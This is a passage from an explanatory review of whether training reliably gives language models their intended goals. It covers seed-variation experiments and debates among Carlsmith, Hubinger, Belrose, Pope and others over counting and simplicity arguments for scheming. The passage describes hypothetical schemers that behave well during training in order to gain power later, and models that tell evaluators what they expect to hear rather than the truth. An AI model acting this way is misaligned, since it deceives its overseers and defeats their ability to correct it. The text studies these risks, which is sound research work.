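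Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked at the full probabilities that five copies of each Pythia model gave to the next token. They measured the gap between two copies by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

where p(s) and q(s) are the two copies' probabilities for token s, and the sum runs over all tokens. The gap is zero if the copies make identical predictions. It shrank between steps 16 and 256, as all copies learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 it grew again, as they began to use context. Every copy was getting better at prediction during this period, but each in its own way. After that the larger models slowly became more alike, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

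At the end of training, copies still differed mostly on rare words, and more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words like "the". The gap on rare words was larger than before training began. This fits the idea that copies agree where the data provide a lot of evidence and diverge where they provide little. The data provide a lot of evidence about grammar, because every text illustrates it. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds under 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up. The median gap between the best and the worst seed was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

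### Skills that only some copies learn

Averaging results across copies of a model can hide an all-or-nothing difference between them. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of copies that could handle the longer sums and one of copies that mostly could not. The share of successful copies rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model at each size might have seen a sudden jump in ability.

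To try this with larger models, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of published language models, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer 80 times, and continued training each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, some of the copies with half a billion parameters learned to give a valid answer and others never did. With more than 20 per cent, all 80 learned it. Every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it with only 10 per cent. Most of the weights were the same in all copies, so this probably understates how much full training runs would differ.

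*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mechanism behind such differences in the Pythia runs. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten copies at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did, at very different points in training. The skill appeared abruptly, when a few attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use) began to select the right tokens. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads into the last version of the model saved before the skill appeared, that version recovered most of the missing performance.

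In these experiments, the seed determined when training found a useful mechanism and, in small models, whether it found one at all. Repeating a sequence correctly lowers the loss, so training consistently favors learning to do it, and larger models all eventually learn. When two goals earn the same reward, training has no such reason to favor one over the other, so the seed's effect on which goal a model learns may not shrink as models grow.

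### Values and preferences

Only a few experiments have compared what copies of a language model favour. The most detailed, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), put copies of the same models through different sequences of training stages. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the training data were survey answers typical of different social groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. A score of 1 means the model always sides with the first group, and 0.5 means it sides with both equally.

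Every model first learned to imitate example answers. Some then went through one or both of two further stages. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's own answers. Models generally exaggerated any imbalance in the training answers. They did so least when DPO came before GRPO, and much more when GRPO came first. The sequence of stages mattered more here than the choice of model or social grouping.

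Liu and colleagues also tested whether later training removes an earlier preference. They prepared eleven versions of one model, whose scores for agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Another round of imitation training on roughly balanced answers brought all eleven scores to about 0.5, while DPO on balanced answers left them close to where they had started. Path dependence therefore depends partly on the training method, and a developer can choose a method that removes earlier preferences.

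Even models with similar scores could differ in how firmly they held their preferences. Liu and colleagues compared models that ended up siding with Republicans. Those that had started out neutral changed more of their answers under all five interventions tested than those that had sided with Republicans from the start. The groups were broad, though, so the models that had sided with Republicans from the start may simply have held more extreme views at the end.

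Studies that varied the fine-tuning seed find moderate effects. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), some human-like reasoning biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another, although the pattern was stable when averaged over three seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness scores after otherwise identical fine-tuning ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 in the most extreme case.

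Pretraining seems to have a deeper effect. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that which prompts a billion-parameter model refuses depends far more on its particular pretraining run than on its data recipe or the seed of its later safety training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, kept different value biases depending on whether they were built on Llama or Gemma. These biases faded with more preference data. This result shows that the effects of early training persist, but not that chance produced the difference, because Llama and Gemma differ in much more than their seeds.

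All these experiments measured answers to questions, not outcomes that an agent pursues across varied situations. Testing whether an agent keeps an early goal would require experiments on agents.

### Where separately trained networks agree

Other research finds that separately trained networks have a lot in common. Some of it studies *mode connectivity*, where a path through parameter space joins two trained networks without the loss rising much. Garipov and colleagues (2018) found curved paths of this kind between separately trained image classifiers.

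A straight path is less likely to work, but this may be only because the two networks order their units differently. Suppose two ReLU units compute the absolute value of x, one by passing on positive inputs and the other by passing on negative inputs with the sign reversed. Swapping the units gives a second network that computes the same function. Halfway between the two networks, all the incoming weights are zero, so the output is always zero and the loss is higher. This rise in loss is called a barrier, and reordering one network's units to match the other's removes it. Ainsworth and colleagues (2022) removed the barrier between some wide image classifiers this way. *The Butterfly Effect* measures barriers before and after reordering to distinguish a change of order from a change of solution.

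Two networks can behave differently even when a path without a barrier connects them. The earlier curves y = x and y = x² fit the same two points, and so does every weighted average of them. The straight path between them therefore has zero loss all the way, although the two curves give different values at x = 2.

For BERT, barriers did coincide with differences in behaviour. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues, who sorted McCoy's 100 copies by whether they were connected in this sense. This produced essentially the same groups as sorting them by whether they relied on the shortcut about shared words.

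Researchers can also compare networks by their internal representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce inside them. Van der Wal and colleagues found that linguistic information took a similar form across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports the same large-scale internal structure in four copies of a small language model, with some unexplained differences in detail.

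Huh and colleagues (2024) made a much stronger claim, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the hypothesis is that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design and training data, and if some learn from text and others from images.

Critics have since questioned the measurements. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that wide networks get higher similarity scores by chance, and that searching many layers for the best match raises the scores further. Correcting for both effects removed most of the evidence for overall convergence, but models still agreed about close neighbours. Two models may both place "wolf" next to "dog", for example, without agreeing on how far either is from "tractor". *From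 Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can remove signs of overall convergence, so the question is still open.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on one common measure of similarity, models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models 0.612, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture. Among the trained models, similarity was concentrated in the early processing of the input and did not extend to how they reasoned. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence fits the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) objects that nobody can assess convergence without first stating which differences between representations count.

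These findings conflict with the seed studies less than they seem to, because the two sets of studies compare different things. Test accuracy is nearly the same from seed to seed because training pushes every copy towards high accuracy. Internal representations are partly alike because the copies share a design and have to draw many of the same distinctions. Behaviour can still differ where the training data don't determine it, because two networks may represent the same features but rely on different ones. For example, McCoy's copies of BERT started from identical pretrained weights, but some learned to use word order and others ignored it.

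### Few repetitions at large scale

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those in commercial use. Because of the cost, Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters, and Zhao and colleagues reset parts of existing models. The largest repeated pretraining that Van der Wal and colleagues list, by Madaan and colleagues (2024), consists of ten runs of a model with 7 billion parameters. Those runs are not public. Each took about 12 times as much computation as the largest PolyPythias run, assuming computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. No published experiment seems to repeat the full training of a frontier model with different seeds, and a developer who could afford a second run would usually rather spend the money on a better model.

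Extrapolating from small models is risky because variation between runs does not always shrink with size. Larger Pythia models agreed more with each other and learned skills more reliably. But the larger BERT varied much more than the smaller one when fine-tuned, and D'Amour and colleagues still found large differences between runs on pixelated images in an image model pretrained on 300 million pictures. A released frontier model is a single run, so researchers cannot tell from it alone which of its preferences another seed would have reproduced.

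## The argument from counting possible goals

Without repeated runs of frontier models, claims about their goals rest largely on argument. The best-known argument is that many different goals would do well in training, so training will probably produce one that nobody intended. Few people dispute its premise that training data can fit more than one goal even when every label is correct.

### Why correct labels can leave the goal open

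Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem based on this fact in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a model learns to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, and a human engineer correctly labels every training example. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict what the engineer would say, and either way it would get every training example right. The two models give different answers only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot. The truthful model then answers "incorrect", while the model that predicts the engineer answers "correct".

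The general result describes goals by utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. Training is *ambiguous* between two utility functions U and Ũ if the same policies are best for both in every training situation. Suppose also that the developers intended U, and that in some new situation every policy that is best for Ũ is very bad for U. An agent that always does what is best for Ũ then earns the highest possible reward in training but competently does the wrong thing in the new situation. This is goal misgeneralisation. A training procedure that may return any agent with the highest reward may return this one.

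Friedl and colleagues prove two results about models that answer questions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest reward copies those mistakes, as the spam filter copied the clerk's treatment of newsletters. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest agent or one that predicts the evaluator's judgments.

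The second result does not establish how likely each outcome is. In the paper's definition, a training procedure is *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could return either. If an undiscovered implicit bias made SGD produce the honest agent with every random seed, the procedure would still count as indifferent. So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but it might not apply to developers who understood the optimizer's biases well enough. It also covers only training that depends on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a model's internal workings as one alternative.

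### The strict and the hazy version

The counting argument is meant to supply the missing probability. In *Scheming AIs*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2023) asks how likely training is to produce a schemer, his term for a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model is like a new employee who works hard on probation only to get a permanent contract. That employee could want the contract for almost any reason, from paying for a boat to stealing the client list, whereas someone who works hard out of love for the job needs that particular motive.

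Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote Carlsmith's strict version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward.
2. A schemer can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals, as long as they concern what happens after the training episode.
3. So among the models that earn high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
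4. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect SGD to select a schemer.

An episode is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to get good results. The second premise assumes that behaving well in training is a good way for the model to gain power later. Carlsmith gives reasons to doubt this. For example, training might keep changing the model's goal while the model behaves well, so its good behaviour would not protect the goal.

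Carlsmith prefers a hazier version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid them all. According to Belrose and Pope, he admits that this argument is "not especially principled". He estimates an overall chance of scheming of about 25 per cent for a model of somewhat better than human ability that has coherent goals, understands its own situation, and has had standard training on long and varied real-world tasks. He bases this estimate on more than counting, and also considers pressures against scheming, such as the extra reasoning it requires. He warns that comparing numbers of goals can mislead if one neglects how strongly training selects among them.

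In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a powerful AI to pursue strange goals that nobody chose, whether or not it schemes during training. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay quotes the reason from the book's website: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope reply with an argument of the same form whose conclusion is false. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, but a network that *overfits* (fits the training data but fails on new inputs) can do almost anything with the new inputs. There are more ways to overfit than to generalise, so by this reasoning we should expect SGD to overfit.

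Belrose and Pope count the possible functions for a network that Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. The network trained on 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions fit those problems perfectly. If one of these were picked at random, with each equally likely, each of its other answers would have a one in 19,999 chance of being right. The share of these functions that get more than half of the other answers right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute. A calculation using logarithms gives about one in 10^185,000,000, yet the trained network generalised.

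Wider networks usually generalise better in practice, but the argument also implies that they should overfit more, since they can compute more functions and most of those generalise badly. Networks are able to compute these bad functions, as the poisoned networks described earlier show, so a lack of ability can't explain why they generalise well.

This reply refutes any counting argument that treats all functions with a perfect training score as equally likely, because SGD is clearly more likely to find some of these functions than others.

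### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has made counting arguments about deceptive models, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He thinks one should count programs or parameter settings, which favours simple functions.

Suppose a program for addition takes 1,000 bits. A program that memorises the 992 training answers needs about 14.3 bits per answer, or about 14,200 bits in total, whatever it does with other inputs. By the padding argument, programs that add are then roughly 2^13,000 times as common among long random programs as programs that memorise. If we count programs, we should therefore expect the network to generalise, so the overfitting parallel does not refute this kind of counting.

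Counting programs less clearly supports the conclusion about scheming. In the discussion below the essay, Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, argues that it does. Specifying a particular goal in a program, such as helpfulness, takes bits, while leaving the goal to whatever random bits come next takes none. Programs with random goals would therefore outnumber programs with the intended goal. Almost any random goal leads to good behaviour in training if the model is capable enough to work out that behaving well there serves its goal. But Byrnes says that counting gives negligible evidence if this kind of scheming is unrealistic for other reasons.

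His comparison can be put into a rough formula. Let k be the number of bits needed to name the intended goal, and e the number of extra bits needed for a schemer's reasoning. Let q be the share of random goals that would lead a capable model to scheme. Then

odds of a schemer against a model with the intended goal ≈ q × 2^(k − e)

With k = 50, e = 20 and q = 1/1,000, the odds are about a million to one in favour of a schemer. If we swap k and e, they are about a trillion to one against. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real network. Carlsmith suspects that k is fairly small, because schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so a schemer saves only the bits needed to point at the right concept. Counting program length also ignores running time, and Byrnes accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty.

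Another commenter objects that once the options have different weights, their number hardly matters. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, nearly all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident it is close to 0.6. This holds for the coin because the options near 0.6 have almost all the weight. But the number of random goals still matters in the formula, just as the number of ways to poison an image classifier did, because many small weights can add up to more than one large one.

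Yudkowsky and Soares's claim has a similar problem. Many goals may fit the training, but if short programs are far more common than long ones, the unintended goals that training produces should mostly be simple, like the dog's "go to the corner", rather than bizarre. A random goal would be likely only if networks left their goals open in the way that Byrnes describes. The commenter also points out that the CoinRun agent learned to go for the coin once researchers had moved it in a few per cent of training levels, although countless strange rules also fitted those levels.

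### Good test results do not identify the goal

The overfitting parallel also has a problem that remains whatever one counts. As in the image experiments, the evidence that networks rarely overfit comes mostly from tests that do not distinguish between goals. Both a schemer and the model that predicts the engineer's labels would do well on such tests, so high scores cannot show how often training produces either one.

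Belrose and Pope write that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that "generalize the way humans want", because otherwise it would not be economically useful. But a system can be useful if it behaves well in the situations where people normally use it, and two goals may lead to different behavior only in unusual situations. Belrose and Pope also cite work by Miller and colleagues in which good performance carried over to test data that looked fairly different from the training data. That work compared many different models, and the link between performance on familiar and unfamiliar data was much weaker among D'Amour and colleagues' copies of a single image classifier.

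Carlsmith similarly responds to the parallel by arguing that SGD's avoidance of overfitting counts against schemers only if they share whatever property SGD avoids. An overfitted network behaves well on the training data and badly elsewhere because it has learned nothing that carries over. A schemer's behavior also changes outside training, but its goal stays the same and only its opportunities differ. If SGD avoids overfitting because it prefers simple functions, we still need to know whether schemers are simple.

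Belrose and Pope give some direct reasons to think SGD disfavours schemers. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it could escape. They also describe deep networks as collections of shallower ones, which would be bad at long chains of if-then reasoning.

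These two reasons are the right kind of evidence because they concern what training favours, but neither is very strong. Language models already have to react sharply to small changes in their input, such as the addition of the word "not". Current models can also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so their depth limits them less than it used to.

### The principle of indifference

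Belrose and Pope trace the failure of both counting arguments to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because manufacturers design them to land on each face equally often. But even with dice, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we gave every final orientation the same probability, we would expect dice to often come to rest on a corner. If we divide the outcomes into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a probability of 50 per cent.

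A post titled *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same objection with Bertrand's paradox, a classic problem in probability. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. Then draw a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three reasonable answers:

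- If we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the opposite third of the circle.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2. The point has to lie in the inner half of the radius.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. The midpoint has to lie in a smaller circle with a quarter of the area.

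Each method draws evenly, but from a different set of possibilities. An even draw over goals has the same problem, because each goal's probability depends on which other goals we list. If we list the dog's possible goals as "bed" and "corner", each gets a probability of one half. If we add "the warmest spot" and "the spot farthest from the door", the probability of "bed" drops to a quarter, although nothing about the dog has changed.

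Carlsmith replies that we can hardly avoid reasoning of this kind. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it would be odd to give a particular resident a 50% chance of being the murderer. Similarly, if a man eats out in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, it seems reasonable to give a lot of weight to his having eaten Chinese food. This would still seem reasonable after learning that he recently chose golf over the cinema, even though the town has far more cinemas than golf courses. Carlsmith thinks that learning SGD does not overfit likewise need not make us confident that it avoids schemers.

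These examples are persuasive partly because they come with an obvious list of things to count: residents are separate people, and restaurants are separate places to choose between. For goals, nobody knows what the list should contain. Even the restaurant example changes if the man chooses a cuisine before a restaurant, since an even spread over cuisines gives Chinese food only a one-third chance.

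A commenter on the 2026 post argues that the choice of list does not matter much, because friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any list unless someone deliberately builds in information that favours them. The post's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments, and answers with an analogy from biology. Only a tiny share of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because it did not draw DNA sequences at random.

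Training data are also specific information, and a language model gets an enormous amount of it from human writing and feedback. The argument therefore depends on what the data leave open. In the code example, they settle almost everything about how to judge code, but not whether to report the truth or the engineer's opinion. The post concludes that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how systems actually train. This seems fair for the hazy version, which gives a reason to take scheming seriously when we know little about what training favours, but cannot justify a particular probability.

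### Whether agents have a goal slot

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed saving the principle of indifference by applying it only to the most fundamental variables. If the way a die spins explains which face lands up, we should spread our probabilities evenly over the spins and use those to work out the probability of each face. Perhaps we could then count goals but not behaviours, because an agent's goal explains its behaviour.

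Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's proposal, and they argue that it would not help anyway because it would require *goal realism*, the view that goals are more fundamental than behaviour. On one version of this view, an agent has a general engine for achieving goals and a separate "goal slot" whose contents could be swapped. Belrose and Pope instead defend *goal reductionism*, the view that a trained agent has many learned habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is a label people may or may not apply to the resulting behaviour.

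One of their arguments is that a goal slot is inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who points out that an engine able to serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one, and cannot take shortcuts that work only for a particular task. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent with one narrow task would have a goal slot, but the argument is weaker for general-purpose systems. A language model that follows instructions already has to pursue whatever goal the user gives it, so its training rewards machinery that can serve many goals.

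Belrose and Pope also argue that an objective inside a system may not describe what the system as a whole pursues. In their example, a hospital planner asks a language model for many possible plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest score. If it searched through an enormous number of plans, they expect it would find ones that fool the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They do not expect it to blackmail the hospital's management into cancelling all surgery. The example makes ambitious scheming look less likely, but it gives little reassurance about other unintended behaviour, because a hospital that never operates is still a bad result.

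Belrose and Pope's third argument starts from a claim by the philosopher Jerry Fodor that natural selection cannot favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, because in the wild both kinds catch the same number of flies. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume that a frog has an inner goal with precise content. In their view, evolution and SGD only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

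Training can still leave an agent's goal undetermined if goals are defined purely by behaviour, as the frog example shows. A scientist could dangle a small black pellet in front of the frog and see whether it snaps. The two descriptions predict different behaviour in this test, even if neither is represented in the frog's brain.

The dispute matters more for the counting argument itself, because without a goal slot there is no natural list of possible contents to count. Byrnes's version also needs something like a slot, a place where the random bits can set the goal. Carlsmith agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if models had goals only in a loose sense. But he points out that explicit goals help explain what people do. For example, someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and know the ticket will get them there. If models come to plan in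 this way, their goals will be real enough for scheming, whether or not they occupy a separate slot.

### What a better count would have to measure

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had read a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay, drew a narrower conclusion from the overfitting parallel. He argued that counting functions gives essentially no evidence that a language model will scheme if developers only make it larger, train it on text and then tune it lightly with human feedback. He did not argue that giving AI systems the intended goals is easy, and he excluded systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously. That exclusion matters more now than it did in 2024, because reinforcement learning on long tasks has become a common part of training.

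Belrose and Pope go much further and put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting the counting argument removes a reason to expect scheming, but it can't justify such a low number. That would take direct evidence that scheming won't happen, and they only briefly sketch their direct evidence about SGD.

Carlsmith also describes two arguments for scheming that depend on the path of training and not just on how many goals would work. A model might acquire a long-term goal early on because the goal happens to produce good results, and start to scheme once it understands its situation. Or turning an existing model into a schemer might be the easiest way for SGD to improve its performance. Counting finished models leaves out both possibilities because it ignores which models training can easily reach.

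Turner thinks a repaired counting argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space produces schemers. This requires knowing how many parameter settings implement each behaviour, which is much harder than counting functions. Even that estimate would not be enough if training favours some regions over others of the same size. The relevant measure is the probability that a given training procedure, with its random starting points, data order and exploration, produces an agent with a particular goal. For small agents, researchers can estimate this probability without counting goals. They can design a task in which two goals earn the same reward, train many agents on it with different seeds, and then test which goal each agent pursues when the two call for different behaviour.

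## The argument that training picks the simplest goal

Counting goals does not show which of them training favours, but their simplicity might. If training favours models with short descriptions, a schemer has an advantage because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so its goal can be very simple. A model with the intended goal has to use as much length as that goal requires. The strength of this argument depends on how length is measured and how much of it a schemer saves.

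### Three meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith separates three meanings of "simple." One is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language such as Python. This is close to Kolmogorov complexity and, like it, depends on the choice of language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls that choice a big open question with no answer in sight.

Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that learners who start from different languages converge as they see more data, so the choice of language matters less over time for ordinary prediction. But training data can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training, so the learner continues to favour whichever goal is shorter in its language.

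Carlsmith mostly uses *parameter simplicity*, which counts an algorithm as simpler if the network needs fewer parameters to encode it. This definition doesn't require choosing an outside language to describe the algorithm. It also suggests why training would favour simplicity, because the network can use the parameters it saves for other computations that increase reward. He leaves open how to measure parameter simplicity.

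People also call a hypothesis simple when they only mean that it is more probable before seeing the evidence. "The dog wants something near the radiator" is simpler in this sense than "the dog wants the corner by the radiator", because it covers more possibilities. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity. It can't support the argument, because saying that training favours schemers for their simplicity then only repeats that training favours them. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes a similar objection to description length. If an efficient language is one that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, we have to know which hypotheses are likely before we can tell which ones have short descriptions.

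The argument therefore needs one of the other two meanings, and evidence that training selects for it. Random draws of networks provide some evidence, but only for input-output functions. Carlsmith also points out that one popular explanation of simplicity bias doesn't carry over to goals. A preference for simple functions helps a network predict the world if the world has simple patterns, but the world contains no true goal for a simple goal to match. A network might still be biased towards simplicity in everything it learns, including its goals.

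### Hubinger's argument

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) argues that training produces schemers by default. He assumes training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Moving the coin during CoinRun training is a small example of such variation.

Hubinger compares three kinds of model that could do equally well in training. The first has the intended goal built in, the second wants to find out what its developers want and do that, and the third is a schemer, which behaves well only to serve some other goal. He likens them to Jesus, Martin Luther and Blaise Pascal, who all follow the Bible, though Pascal does so only to stay out of hell.

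Suppose first that path dependence is low, so that every run ends at much the same simple solution. Hubinger divides a model into three parts:

length of the model = world model + search procedure + goal

The world model is the model's knowledge of how things work, and the search procedure finds ways to reach a goal. All three kinds of model need roughly the same knowledge and planning ability, so only the last term differs. A model with the intended goal built in must contain a full description of that goal. A model whose goal is to find out the intended goal needs an instruction that identifies the right thing in every training situation. The schemer needs only the shortest possible long-term goal. As the developers' aims get more complicated, the first two models get longer but the schemer doesn't, so the schemer eventually becomes the shortest.

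This argument depends on the intended goal being complicated. Hubinger is less worried about models trained only to predict text, because prediction is a simple objective. Carlsmith adds that developers may want something as simple as collecting gold coins within one episode.

Carlsmith also doubts that only the goal differs in length. A schemer has to reason about reward and about when to stop behaving well, which may require extra parameters. Hubinger answers that the schemer does this reasoning each time it runs, so it uses computation but doesn't add to the model's length. He presents the three-part division as a convenient simplification and expects real models to be messier.

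If path dependence is high, Hubinger's argument no longer relies on simplicity. Early in training, the model picks up rough proxy goals, such as going right or moving towards coin-like objects. It also learns about the world, including how its training works. Hubinger expects this knowledge to improve faster than the proxies, so that the model knows more about what earns reward than its goals reflect. Training could close this gap by perfecting the proxies or by replacing them with a reference to what the developers want, but Hubinger thinks it is easier to turn them into long-term goals. A model that wants coins for ever can work out that it should behave well now and collect coins later. Its reward then hardly depends on what its goal is, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change.

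One critic of the talk doubted that this last change is so easy. The model must already be able to plan over long periods, and some proxies, such as "start wrapping up when time is short", only make sense within a task. If the model already has a full concept of what its developers want, making that concept its goal may be just as small a change.

In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, and later seed experiments have not settled the question for large models. In his low path dependence case, every seed should produce about the same very short goal, whatever the training was about. In his high path dependence case, the goal should be left over from early training and could differ between seeds.

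### What it costs to point at a goal

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, but he thinks this saves very few parameters. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts about as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer needs such concepts too, so it can save only the parameters that turn one into a goal.

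In Hubinger's terms, the goal is then a *pointer* to some part of the world model. Imagine that the model stores its concepts in a numbered list and that its goal is simply one of the numbers. If the list has 2⁵⁰ entries, about a million billion, a different string of 50 binary digits can label each one. With a reasonably efficient numbering, the average pointer therefore takes no more than 50 bits. Carlsmith allows one parameter per bit, which makes 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model. (Computers usually store 16 or 32 bits per parameter, so even this is generous.)

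Whether such a small saving could decide the outcome depends on why training favours simplicity. If it does so because spare parameters improve performance, 50 parameters are negligible. Suppose that doubling a model's size lowers its loss by 5 per cent. On the same trend, adding 50 parameters to a trillion-parameter model would lower its loss by about four parts in a trillion, far less than the loss varies from one batch of data to the next.

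If training samples solutions by volume, however, and a solution's volume shrinks as 2^(−k) with its length k, then a goal that is 50 bits shorter has 2⁵⁰ times the volume, an advantage of about 10¹⁵ to one. The trillion other parameters don't affect this ratio because their contribution cancels, as the total length did in the padding argument. Carlsmith's fraction is therefore the wrong measure for this mechanism, although it is the right one for the other.

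But even an advantage of 10¹⁵ is small compared with the evidence in a large training set. This advantage is about 50 bits, which equals 50 × ln 2, or about 35 units of total loss, in the free energy formula from singular learning theory. With a million examples, the formula favors the intended goal if its loss per example is lower by more than 0.000035. With 400 billion examples, a difference of about one ten-billionth is enough. Simplicity therefore matters only when goals have almost the same training loss. Hubinger assumes that schemers meet this condition, since they try to behave just as the developers want, but the result could be reversed if scheming raised the loss even slightly. The formula comes from Bayesian inference, so it is only a rough guide to reinforcement learning.

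The saving may also be well below 50 bits, since it is the difference in length between two pointers. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the intended goal is at position 12,634 in the list and some goal suitable for a schemer is among the first 100. If pointing to position n takes about log₂ n bits, the schemer's pointer is about 7 bits shorter, an advantage of roughly 126 to one.

A complex concept also doesn't need a long pointer. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but once a model has both concepts, it isn't clear why pursuing wabi-sabi should take more parameters than pursuing pleasure. An efficient list would give short numbers to the concepts the model uses most. A concept that accounts for one in every 1,000 look-ups would get a number about 10 bits long. A model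 trained to follow instructions presumably uses its concept of what the user wants all the time, so the pointer to that concept could be among the shortest. Carlsmith argues more generally that if relevance in training makes a concept easier to pursue, this helps the intended goal and reward as well as the schemer's goal.

Carlsmith's pointer calculation assumes that the model stores its concepts. The critic who doubted Hubinger's story about long-term goals had also objected that every model could point to the intended goal, but changed position after talking to Hubinger. Under a pure preference for short programs, the weights might hold little more than the laws of physics and a search procedure, and the model would work out everything else each time it ran. It would have no stored concept of honesty to point to, so the intended goal would need a full description, while a goal about atoms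 would need almost none. But such a model would need an absurd amount of computation. Language models seem to store many human concepts in their weights, so the pointer calculation fits them better.

Hubinger describes the problem as some number of bits "underwater", where the number represents how strongly training favours a schemer over a model developers would want. He thinks developers could probably make up a deficit of 10 bits, which would mean that about one training run in a thousand produces a good model. A deficit of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. He doesn't claim to know which figure is closer to the truth.

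### Maximizing hydrogen

If training selects very strongly for simple goals and the path it takes doesn't affect the result, a schemer should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained only to collect gold coins would secretly have the goal "maximize hydrogen", although hydrogen never came up in training. He is sceptical of such predictions and notes that schemers in stories usually have goals with a clearer origin, such as getting gold things for ever.

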